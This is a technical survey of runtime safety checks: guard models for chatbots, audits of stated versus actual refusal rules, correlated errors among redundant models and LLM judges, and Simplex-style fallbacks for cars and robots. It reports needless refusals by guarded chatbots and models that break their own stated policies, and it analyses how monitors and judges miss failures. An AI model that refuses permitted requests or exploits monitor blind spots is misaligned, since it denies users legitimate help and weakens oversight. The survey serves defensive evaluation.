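The chatbot drafts an answer. A language model then receives the request, the draft and a list of 16 statements (predicates), such as "the response refuses". For each statement, the software reads the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as its next word. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the statement's probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. ProbLog combines these probabilities using rules such as "if the request is about weapons and the response gives steps, the answer is unsafe". If the probability from any rule for unsafe answers exceeds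 0.5, the chatbot must refuse or rewrite. If none does, but the probability from a rule for needless refusals exceeds 0.5, it must answer helpfully. Otherwise, the software recommends keeping the draft.

The software uses the probability of the strongest single rule instead of the probability that at least one rule applies. Otherwise, eight independent rules at 0.1 each would give a 57 per cent chance of a violation, even though none of them has much support.

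One test prompt asked how to blow up a balloon, and the draft refused. The model scored "the response refuses" at 0.867 and "the context is benign" at 0.621. The product is about 0.54, so the system recommended a helpful answer. Another prompt asked how to obtain someone else's official record. The model scored "the request is harmful" at only 0.060 and "the response gives harmful instructions" at 0.107. The product is about 0.006, so the system kept the draft, and the final answer directed the user to the right government office. The test counted this as a failure, although Chatterji and colleagues consider the answer arguably safe. They attribute the result to the facts rather than the logic, and suggest adding statements about whose record it is and whether the user has permission.

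The main advantage of the design is that it lets you locate a mistake in this way, but its rules only work forwards. If the model gives 0.9 to both "the response refuses" and "the response gives steps", the rules draw conclusions from both and don't flag the tension between them.

The researchers tested four methods on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark. The judge in the third row is a language model that reads the policy and the draft and gives a verdict directly.

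| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Needless refusals on safe prompts | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 15 |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30 |

PL-Guard let through one harmful answer, compared with 12 for the judge, but it refused 36 safe requests, compared with 13 for the judge. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The researchers wrote the policy for this benchmark, so the guard may do worse on other text. Nobody has checked whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that statements with a score of 0.75 are true about three quarters of the time, so the threshold of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary.

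*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that several guards meant to be deterministic still use language models to write their rules or to run them. *SCOPE* (2026) also compiles written policies into programs of this kind. In all such designs, a proof about the logic does not cover the language model's output.

### When the explanation and the verdict disagree

Some guard models write an explanation before giving a verdict, so an operator can check whether the two conflict within a single output. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such failures in *ConsisGuard*. In under-enforcement, the explanation identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe". In over-enforcement, the explanation describes a harmless request but the verdict is "unsafe".

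They score each output on two questions. Policy grounding measures whether the explanation applies the written policy correctly, and decision entailment measures whether the verdict follows from the explanation. A language model gives the marks, and the overall score is a weighted average:

*S* = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much grounding counts. Both parts are necessary. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process, and the guard explains that this is a request to kill a living being and labels it unsafe. The verdict follows perfectly from the explanation, so entailment might get 10 out of 10, but grounding might get 2. With λ at 0.5 the overall score is 6. A correct explanation (10) followed by the opposite verdict (2) gets the same 6, so anyone who wants to repair the guard needs the two marks separately.

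ConsisGuard uses the score to choose its training data. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the policy, a text and the correct label, and writes an explanation that leads to the label. The researchers discard low-scoring examples and train a smaller model on the rest. They then find the attention heads (small components of the network) that most affect the explanation and those that most affect the verdict. A second round of training pushes the activity of both groups towards its pattern in high-scoring examples.

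Wang and colleagues report that under- and over-enforcement both fell, but their tables give only the overall consistency score. For prompts, the score rose from 8.02 out of 10 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to 9.39 after training, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score by about 70 per cent. Another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 8.39, which would make the reduction about 60 per cent, so small differences in this score mean little.

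ConsisGuard was slightly more accurate than an earlier guard, GuardReasoner-8B. Across five sets of prompts, its average F1 was 81.58 out of 100, against 80.82 for GuardReasoner-8B. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. ConsisGuard scored higher on all five sets, which makes pure luck less likely, but its lead was mostly about a point or less.

In the paper's other experiments, consistency and accuracy were only loosely related. A version of the guard trained without the filtered explanations had a consistency score of 9.13 and an F1 of 75.90, while one trained without the attention-head step had nearly the same consistency score, 9.11, but an F1 of 81.10. A version trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, was more consistent than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but less accurate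 (80.69 against 81.58).

It is also unclear whether guards need to explain their verdicts to be accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained the same base model to give its verdict directly, and it performed as well as GuardReasoner's method. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that guards with explanations don't consistently beat those without, and that their developers generally haven't tested whether the explanations are faithful. The better argument for explanations is that people can audit them, but an audit is useful only if the explanation reflects what produced the verdict. ConsisGuard's explanations may not, because the larger model that wrote its training explanations was given the label first, and a guard trained on them could learn to write explanations that suit its verdicts.

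A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) applied this test to guards that predict the consequences of an AI agent's next action and pass the prediction to the agent. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised one agent's safety score by 3.46 points and lowered its task completion by 10.49 points. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 out of 100 but task completion of only 13.7. The safety score alone was therefore no evidence that the predictions were good.

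### When stated rules and behaviour disagree

Training can also lead a chatbot to refuse requests without a separate guard. Nobody has a complete list of the rules it follows. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) uses a method called the Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit to compare the rules models state when asked with how they behave.

The audit tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini on 45 categories of possibly harmful requests. For each category, Mittal asked each model when it refuses, when it complies and whether the wording matters. A judge model then sorted the replies into four types: absolute rules, which have no exceptions; conditional rules, which name some exceptions; adaptive rules, which also depend on how the user frames the request; and opaque replies, which are too vague to test. Each model then received test prompts in new conversations that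 didn't mention its stated rules. A model's score is the share of its responses that matched those rules, averaged over the categories.

Over 47,496 observations, the consistency scores were 0.245 for Llama, 0.294 for DeepSeek, 0.545 for GPT-4.1 and 0.800 for o4-mini. The score leaves out categories for which a model gave no testable rule, so a model can look more consistent by giving fewer testable rules. This excluded 13 categories (29 per cent) for o4-mini, often because it declined to describe its policy at all. Counting them as failures lowers its score to 0.568, only just above GPT-4.1's.

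A low consistency score may mean that the stated rule is at fault rather than the behaviour. DeepSeek stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytising, but then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It broke that rule on all ten prompts in the category. Many people would consider the post harmless and the rule too strict.

Mittal acknowledges that a model's description of its own policy is only a proxy for whatever governs its behaviour. The questions may also push models towards firmer commitments than they would otherwise make, which would exaggerate the inconsistency. All 14,072 mismatches came from one of the three benchmarks. This is odd, because under the study's scoring rules a model whose stated policy is to refuse everything in a category should also fail when it answers a harmless prompt in that category. The harmless prompts probably dropped out of the scores.

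The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models under test, although the paper describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, assigned the same type to 156 of the 180 stated rules, and the paper found no sign that DeepSeek favoured itself. Most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini, where GPT-4o classed 13 rules as opaque that DeepSeek had classed as absolute. Reclassifying them could roughly double the number of categories without a testable rule. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current chatbots.

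### Live checks and audits

R2-Guard and PL-Guard check every text while the system is running. R2-Guard takes about 1.35 seconds per text and spends nearly all of that computing the learned scores. PL-Guard takes 30 seconds, including the time to write the answer, which would be too slow for most conversations. Model assertions can also run live, and Kang and colleagues suggest using them to shut down an autopilot. A system could also check a guard's paraphrase consistency live, but with three paraphrases the guard would have to give four verdicts instead of one.

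The researchers use ConsisGuard's consistency score to select training data and to evaluate the finished guard. Once the guard is in service, nothing checks whether its explanation agrees with its verdict. The Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit and the tests by Fluri and colleagues are also audits, which estimate how often a model is inconsistent but don't stop a particular bad answer. A live check can stop one only if a failure triggers a response, such as a refusal or a review by a person.

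### Checking the judge

A flicker assertion is a few lines of code that an engineer can read. The judge that scores ConsisGuard's explanations is a language model, so it too is a learned model with no physical law to check it against. Wang and colleagues warn that the scores may inherit the judge's biases.

Even a fairly good judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 verdicts contradict their explanations. A judge that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If developers discard all 67 flagged outputs, most of what they throw away will be good examples. Reporting 67 as the number of inconsistencies would more than triple the true figure.

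The choice of judge can also change a study's results. In the PL-Guard experiment, a language model labelled 14.4 per cent of answers to safe prompts as needless refusals, while a search for phrases such as "I cannot" flagged 34.0 per cent of the same answers. Chatterji and colleagues trust the language model more, because the search also flags answers that merely contain a caveat, but they treat the model's labels as estimates. Agreement between two judges is only limited evidence that they are right, because they may make the same errors.

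Developers can test a judge by taking explanations that people have confirmed as matching their verdicts, reversing the verdicts, and counting how often the judge's score falls. This shows whether the judge detects blatant contradictions, but people still need to check for subtle ones, and studies rarely use many readers. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), one annotator compared a guard's explanations with its verdicts on 100 examples and found that they generally agreed. Even if all 100 had agreed, 3 per cent of all outputs could still contain a contradiction.

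## What redundant models can and cannot reveal

Engineers build redundant systems, in which several components do the same job, because a disagreement between components can expose an error that no written rule covers. But two judges, detectors or control programs can agree because they share an error, so the value of the extra components depends on how often they all fail at once.

### Comparing, voting and checking

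The simplest arrangement runs two channels and compares their outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and switched the signals to red when the results differed.

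A comparison can't establish which channel is wrong, so the system needs a response that is safe whichever one is wrong, such as a red signal. The A310 could fly on and land with backup procedures.

A system with three channels can take a majority vote. If one channel differs from the other two, the system uses the majority's output and keeps running. The majority is wrong when two channels make the same mistake.

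Engineers can also pair a complex component with a checker that does only part of the component's job. The checker couldn't drive the car, but it is simple enough to analyse thoroughly, so the system follows the checker on the hazards it covers. The controller monitor and the shield work this way.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system must answer correctly. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

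Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels. These common-cause failures happen once in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so they add little to the pair's failure rate. The pair is therefore about ten times as reliable as one channel, rather than 1,000 times as reliable.

If the same cause also disables a third channel, a two-out-of-three vote still fails about once in 10,000 demands. The third channel mainly keeps the system running, because two working channels can outvote one that fails. With only two channels, a lone failure causes a disagreement and stops the system about 1,800 times in a million demands.

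Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for the rate at which two models make the same mistake. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

With both error rates at 0.001 and ρ at 0.1, the joint rate is again about one in 10,000, and the second term accounts for 99 per cent of it. With error rates of 25 per cent and ρ at 0.3, the joint rate is 11.9 per cent, and the second term accounts for slightly less than half. Correlation therefore matters most for channels that rarely fail, which are the ones safety engineers want to use.

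### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming, the idea of running several independently written programs, dates from 1978. Knight and Leveson tested its central assumption, that such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

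Six of the programs never failed, and 23 in all succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas the study's statistics imply about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were far worse than this tenfold excess suggests. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, from the other university, failed on every one of those tests. Independence would predict a joint failure about once in three million tests. (The study counted any error in 241 outputs as a failure, so two programs that failed together may have given different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch.)

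About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already debugged.

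The study used only one task, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it. They had originally concluded only that using several versions may still help, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

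Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. This weakens the old objection that multiple versions cost too much, but the versions may have more in common if one model writes them all.

### Neural networks that miss the same objects

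Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors among networks that detect objects in images from a driving simulator. They collected 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras. For each combination of detectors, they calculated the average share of objects that every detector got wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections.

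| Detectors | Share that all got wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% |
| YOLOv8n on five camera views | 9.7% |
| Five different networks on one view | 4.4% |

A second network from the YOLO family covered only about a fifth of the first one's errors, whereas FCOS, which has a different design, covered about three fifths. Adding one network with a different design also worked slightly better than adding four cameras.

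These figures show what an ideal combination could achieve, since a real system doesn't know which detector is right. A majority vote among four different networks scored 0.609 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.588 for the best single network. Requiring all five networks to agree lowered the score to 0.410. Adding the side cameras lowered accuracy under every voting rule, partly because the researchers scored those cameras on the objects visible from the centre.

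### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. On a leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

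When models share errors, a majority vote of many models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

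Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent.

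The correct answer in this study was the majority view of 100 people. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on sentences where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's study, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9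 per cent. At these error rates, replacing a model with a more accurate one can help more than replacing it with one from another company.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions about the future, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### Why separate models share errors

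Training data is one likely cause of shared errors. If no training image shows an overturned lorry, two networks may both fail to recognise one, even if different teams trained them. Labels can also spread errors, because many developers train on the same public datasets. If the annotators left out a type of object, every model trained on that dataset may miss it.

Architecture matters because it influences which patterns a network learns easily, as the YOLO pairs suggest. But networks with different architectures can still fail together if they share a sensor. If glare hides a pedestrian from the only camera, adding more detectors won't help, because they all receive the same pixels. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen helps little. Redundant hardware can fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts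 of a triple system.

Some inputs are also hard for everyone, but this shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation. Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with a simulation in which the judges voted independently on items of matching difficulty. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 to 34 per cent of the panel's shortfall, depending on the dataset and method.

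### A lidar check with a provable range

If networks fail together because they learn similar things from similar data, an obvious remedy is a checker that is not learned. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a learned object detector with a geometric one. It follows the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified component can take over from a complex one.

The geometric detector uses a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a stack of laser beams. The lowest beam has to hit the road. The software then works upwards through the stack and calculates the slope from each point to the next. Along a flat road the slope is close to zero, but when the next point is on the back of a car, the slope jumps. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the software marks an obstacle, without needing to identify what kind of object it is.

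Because the method is simple geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it detects. The main limit is the spacing of the beams. For example, a beam that leaves a sensor 2.3 m above the road and slopes down by 2 degrees is still 0.55 m above the road after 50 m. It would pass over a half-metre box there, and the next beam down may already have hit the road in front of the box. The proof gives the minimum detectable height at each distance, so engineers can work out how far away the software is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height.

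The braking rule for the wall converts that distance into a speed limit. The response time is the software's longest delay, and the rule assumes the car doesn't accelerate during it. In the simulated test, the car could brake at 7.5 m/s², the delay was 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high. The resulting limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which implies a stopping distance of about 21 m, although the lidar's range was 100 m.

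As the car drives, the software compares the two sets of detections. The car brakes if it could hit an obstacle that the geometric detector found and the learned one missed. Unlike voting, this design doesn't rely on the two detectors failing independently. If the theorem's conditions hold, the geometric detector finds the obstacle however badly the learned one performs.

The researchers checked the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that a car could have hit. An automatic test counted 7,402 as detected and flagged 163 as possible misses. After inspecting these by hand, the researchers blamed 153 on inaccurate labels and 10 on a detector that had split one vehicle into two, which left no real misses. They then ran simulations with an obstacle removed from the learned detector's output. Below the speed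 limit, the results matched those of a car that braked from the start.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it depends on how clear the air is. With the paper's typical values, haze cuts the lidar's range from 100 m to 10 m, which would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 m, but the simulated lidar's lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 m away, so the method has no road point to start from and cannot give a guarantee.

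### Asking the learned layer to try again

A car that brakes for every missed obstacle may stop for one that is not in its way. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such stops by letting the learned layer and the safety layer exchange information.

When the learned layer proposes an action, the safety layer checks it and accepts it if it passes. If the action fails, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new action, which it checks in the same way. If that fails too, the safety layer overrides the learned layer with its own safe action, such as braking.

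The result is provably always safe if the check is sound, so that any action that passes it is safe, and if the car is always in a state from which the safety layer has a safe action, so that the override is safe. But the theorem treats the decision as instantaneous, and a second attempt takes time. If it added 0.1 seconds to the delay in the Perception Simplex simulation, the speed limit would fall from 17.7 to about 17.0 m/s.

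Information also flows from learned functions to the safety layer, which safety standards usually forbid because an error in a learned output could then corrupt that layer. Bansal and colleagues allow it under a condition that depends on where the learned function lies relative to the learned obstacle detector that the safety layer backs up. They determine this from a graph of the software's functions, with an arrow from each function to those that depend on it.

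- The safety layer may use a function if no chain of arrows links it to the obstacle detector in either direction. Their example is lane detection.
- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preprocessing, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and its backup.
- They also exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

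With lane information, the car can brake for an obstacle in its own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane and ignore the rest. The original guarantee was that the car stays safe if only obstacle detection fails. Using the lane detector preserves this guarantee, because it already assumes that the lane detector is correct and the brakes work.

The new link increases the risk when both detectors fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20 per cent of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50 per cent of the time without a safety layer, and a lane error corrupts the safety layer 50 per cent of the time. By the paper's formulas, a double failure then causes a crash in 60 per cent of cases without a safety layer, 20 per cent with Perception Simplex and 40 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but in this invented example the risk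 is twice as high with Synergistic Simplex as with Perception Simplex.

How much this matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. The paper's condition rules out a chain of arrows between them but not a common cause. In the experiment, both outputs came from one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, which used the same camera and lidar data for both. Fog, or a fault in the network, could corrupt the detected lanes and hide the obstacle at the same time.

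The evaluation did not test that case. In a driving simulator, the researchers recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, ten times for each design. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed every time, and both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in 10 per cent of runs and the version with lane information in 70 per cent.

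TransFuser++ can't accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the request for a second attempt in a different simulator with a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. These results show that the mechanism works, but no single system has used both links. The experiments also assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lanes.

### What imperfect redundancy is worth

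Channels with correlated errors can still be worth having. If two channels share a tenth of their failures, both fail together only a tenth as often as one fails. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, 162 pairs combined a program from each university. In 126 of these pairs, the two programs never failed on the same test, though 72 of the 126 included a program that never failed at all. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that a diverse group of language models beat a group of similar ones of matching quality.

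The gain also depends on how the channels are combined. If a system stops whenever two channels disagree, an error gets through only when both make it, so the pair can't let through more errors than the better channel alone, though it stops more often. A majority vote can let through more errors than its best member, because weaker members can outvote a stronger one, as in the test on Colombian law.

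A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, therefore can't just multiply the channels' failure rates. Engineers have to test the channels together, on the same demands, and count how often the whole arrangement fails. With three or more channels, even knowing how strongly each pair's failures are correlated is not enough to calculate that rate. Suppose two systems each have three channels and face four equally common situations. In system A, a different pair of channels fails in each of the first three situations, and none fails in the fourth. In system B, a different channel fails alone in each of the first three, and all three fail in the fourth. In both systems, each channel fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, but a majority vote is wrong three quarters of the time in A and a quarter of the time in B.

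Chen found a similar gap in practice. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. Because 17 questions is a small number, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A cautious safety case should use 8.1 per cent.

Engineers need far more tests to show that joint failures are very rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two channels fail together less than once in 10,000 demands, they need about 30,000 representative demands without a joint failure. For a limit of once in a million, they need about three million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify the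 assumption that the channels fail independently.

Operators can find some shared errors while the models are in service, without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose this happens on 6 of 100 pairs of claims, and on another 4 both models accept only the false claim. The check finds the 6 but misses the 4, so it can disprove that shared errors are rare but can't prove it.

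For a checker like the one in Perception Simplex, engineers have to measure whether the theorem's conditions hold on the road, including those on the lidar's range in the current weather, the braking force and the software's delay. They also need to measure how often those conditions fail when the learned detector is performing poorly. Fog is an obvious first case to test, because it both shortens the lidar's range and blurs the camera image.

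## Switching to a fallback in time

A monitor can detect every danger and still fail to prevent a crash, because the fallback needs time and space to work. Engineers have to decide how early to switch, what to switch to and when to switch back. They usually start from the Simplex architecture, after which Perception Simplex is named.

### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes how factories could replace control software without shutting down. Many kept outdated programs because a faulty update could halt production. Running several copies and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them, and if they upgrade a majority, the upgraded copies win the vote even when they share a bug. Sha and colleagues therefore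 judged a new controller by its effect on the machine instead of comparing its outputs with the old controller's. To demonstrate the idea, they balanced a pendulum upright and invited the audience to put bugs into the controller while it ran.

The design pairs a complex controller that does the job well but that nobody can verify with a simple, verified backup that does it adequately. A monitor checks what the complex controller is about to do, and a switch gives control to the backup when the check fails. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

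In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast program may contain bugs, while a slow one, BubbleSort, has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, with a time limit. A small verified component lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, BubbleSort sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

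The timer matters as much as the check. If the list is due in 10 seconds and BubbleSort needs 8, the fast program can run for at most 2. If it hasn't finished by then, the system must switch to BubbleSort even if nothing has gone wrong, because a later failure would leave too little time for BubbleSort to finish.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's monitor checks only the command's effect, rejecting any command that might make the machine unstable. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from service. Its normal control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

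None of this helps if the same fault disables both the complex controller and the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating-system crash can also disable the monitor or the backup. One remedy Sha describes is to build the backup into a separate programmable chip, where an operating-system fault can't affect it.

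### Safe, recoverable and quiet

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes three nested sets of states that determine when to switch. Safe states break no safety rule. Recoverable states are the safe states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The third set is smaller still, to allow for delay, and the monitor triggers the switch when the system leaves it.

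Take a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s², with a stationary obstacle ahead.

- The car is safe at any gap above zero, because it hasn't hit anything.
- It is recoverable if the gap is at least 40 m, the distance it needs to stop.
- The monitor stays quiet above 50 m, because detection and switching take half a second and the car covers 10 m in that time.

The 10 m margin is the fastest rate at which the gap can shrink, multiplied by the half-second delay. If the complex controller might also accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay, the limit rises to about 54 m, as in the braking rule for the wall.

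If the alarm comes at 30 m, the car is still safe but no longer recoverable. Even if the brakes act at once, it reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s. With the half-second delay, braking starts at 20 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

In 1995, Sha and colleagues measured the safety margin as a distance, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. For a moving car, the margin also depends on speed. A gap of 30 m is more than enough at 10 m/s, where the car needs 15 m to stop, including the distance it travels during the delay, but it is too short at 20 m/s.

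Obstacles also move, so a backup that eventually recovers the system may do so too late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing methods for designing backups because they set no deadline for recovery, and proposes a method that sets one.

### How much warning a real robot needed

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how far ahead a monitor has to predict. Their wheeled robot must stay within 1 m of a path it is following, as a delivery robot on a pavement might have to. The backup is a simple path-following program with a slower and a faster version. Before the tests, the researchers computed the states from which each version can bring the robot back to the path without it straying more than 1 m, for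 different path curvatures. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicts where the current command will lead and checks whether either version could recover from there.

The researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one control period ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m across 4,000 runs. The real robot, driving in circles at about 1 m/s, did much worse.

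| How far ahead the monitor looked | Furthest the real robot strayed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The monitor switched to the fallback too late because its equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the motors' response time. The robot was therefore already in more danger than the monitor calculated. Slow computation wasn't the cause, since the monitor took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst. Jäger and colleagues fixed the problem by making the monitor check further ahead, but they chose how far by experiment, so the proof doesn't cover that choice.

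Backups that work well alone can fail when a system switches between them. At 0.5 seconds, each version of the backup kept the robot within 1 m when used alone. All three violations occurred in the setup that could use both, when the system switched directly to the faster version during a recovery.

The researchers then gave the robot a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person, and set the monitor to look 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed one brief intervention per run, not counting those at the start and end. These results are encouraging, but three runs are too few to show that the margin is sufficient.

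### The price of false alarms

An earlier alarm gives the backup more room, but it also makes unnecessary interventions more likely. Suppose a car's monitor runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 100,000. The car then brakes unnecessarily about every three hours, and with 1,000 such cars driving at once, it happens every ten seconds. If each car meets a real emergency once in 1,000 hours, there are about 360 false alarms for every real one, and each risks a rear-end collision.

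Engineers can set the system to switch only after three failed checks in a row. The third check comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m in that time, so the first failed check has to come at 54 m instead of 50 m. Glare that causes one false alarm will often cause another at the next check. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would practically never happen. If false alarms start as often as before and each has an even chance of continuing to the next check, a quarter of them last for three checks, and the car still brakes unnecessarily about every 11 hours.

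The rule can also suppress real alarms. A monitor that detects a danger on 90 per cent of checks, independently each time, has a 73 per cent chance of detecting it three times in a row. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which compares ways to supervise a driving model in a simulator, includes an example. One monitor slows the car only after three consecutive warnings that the driving model's choice seems uncertain. As the car approached a pedestrian in its lane, there were fewer than three warnings in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian.

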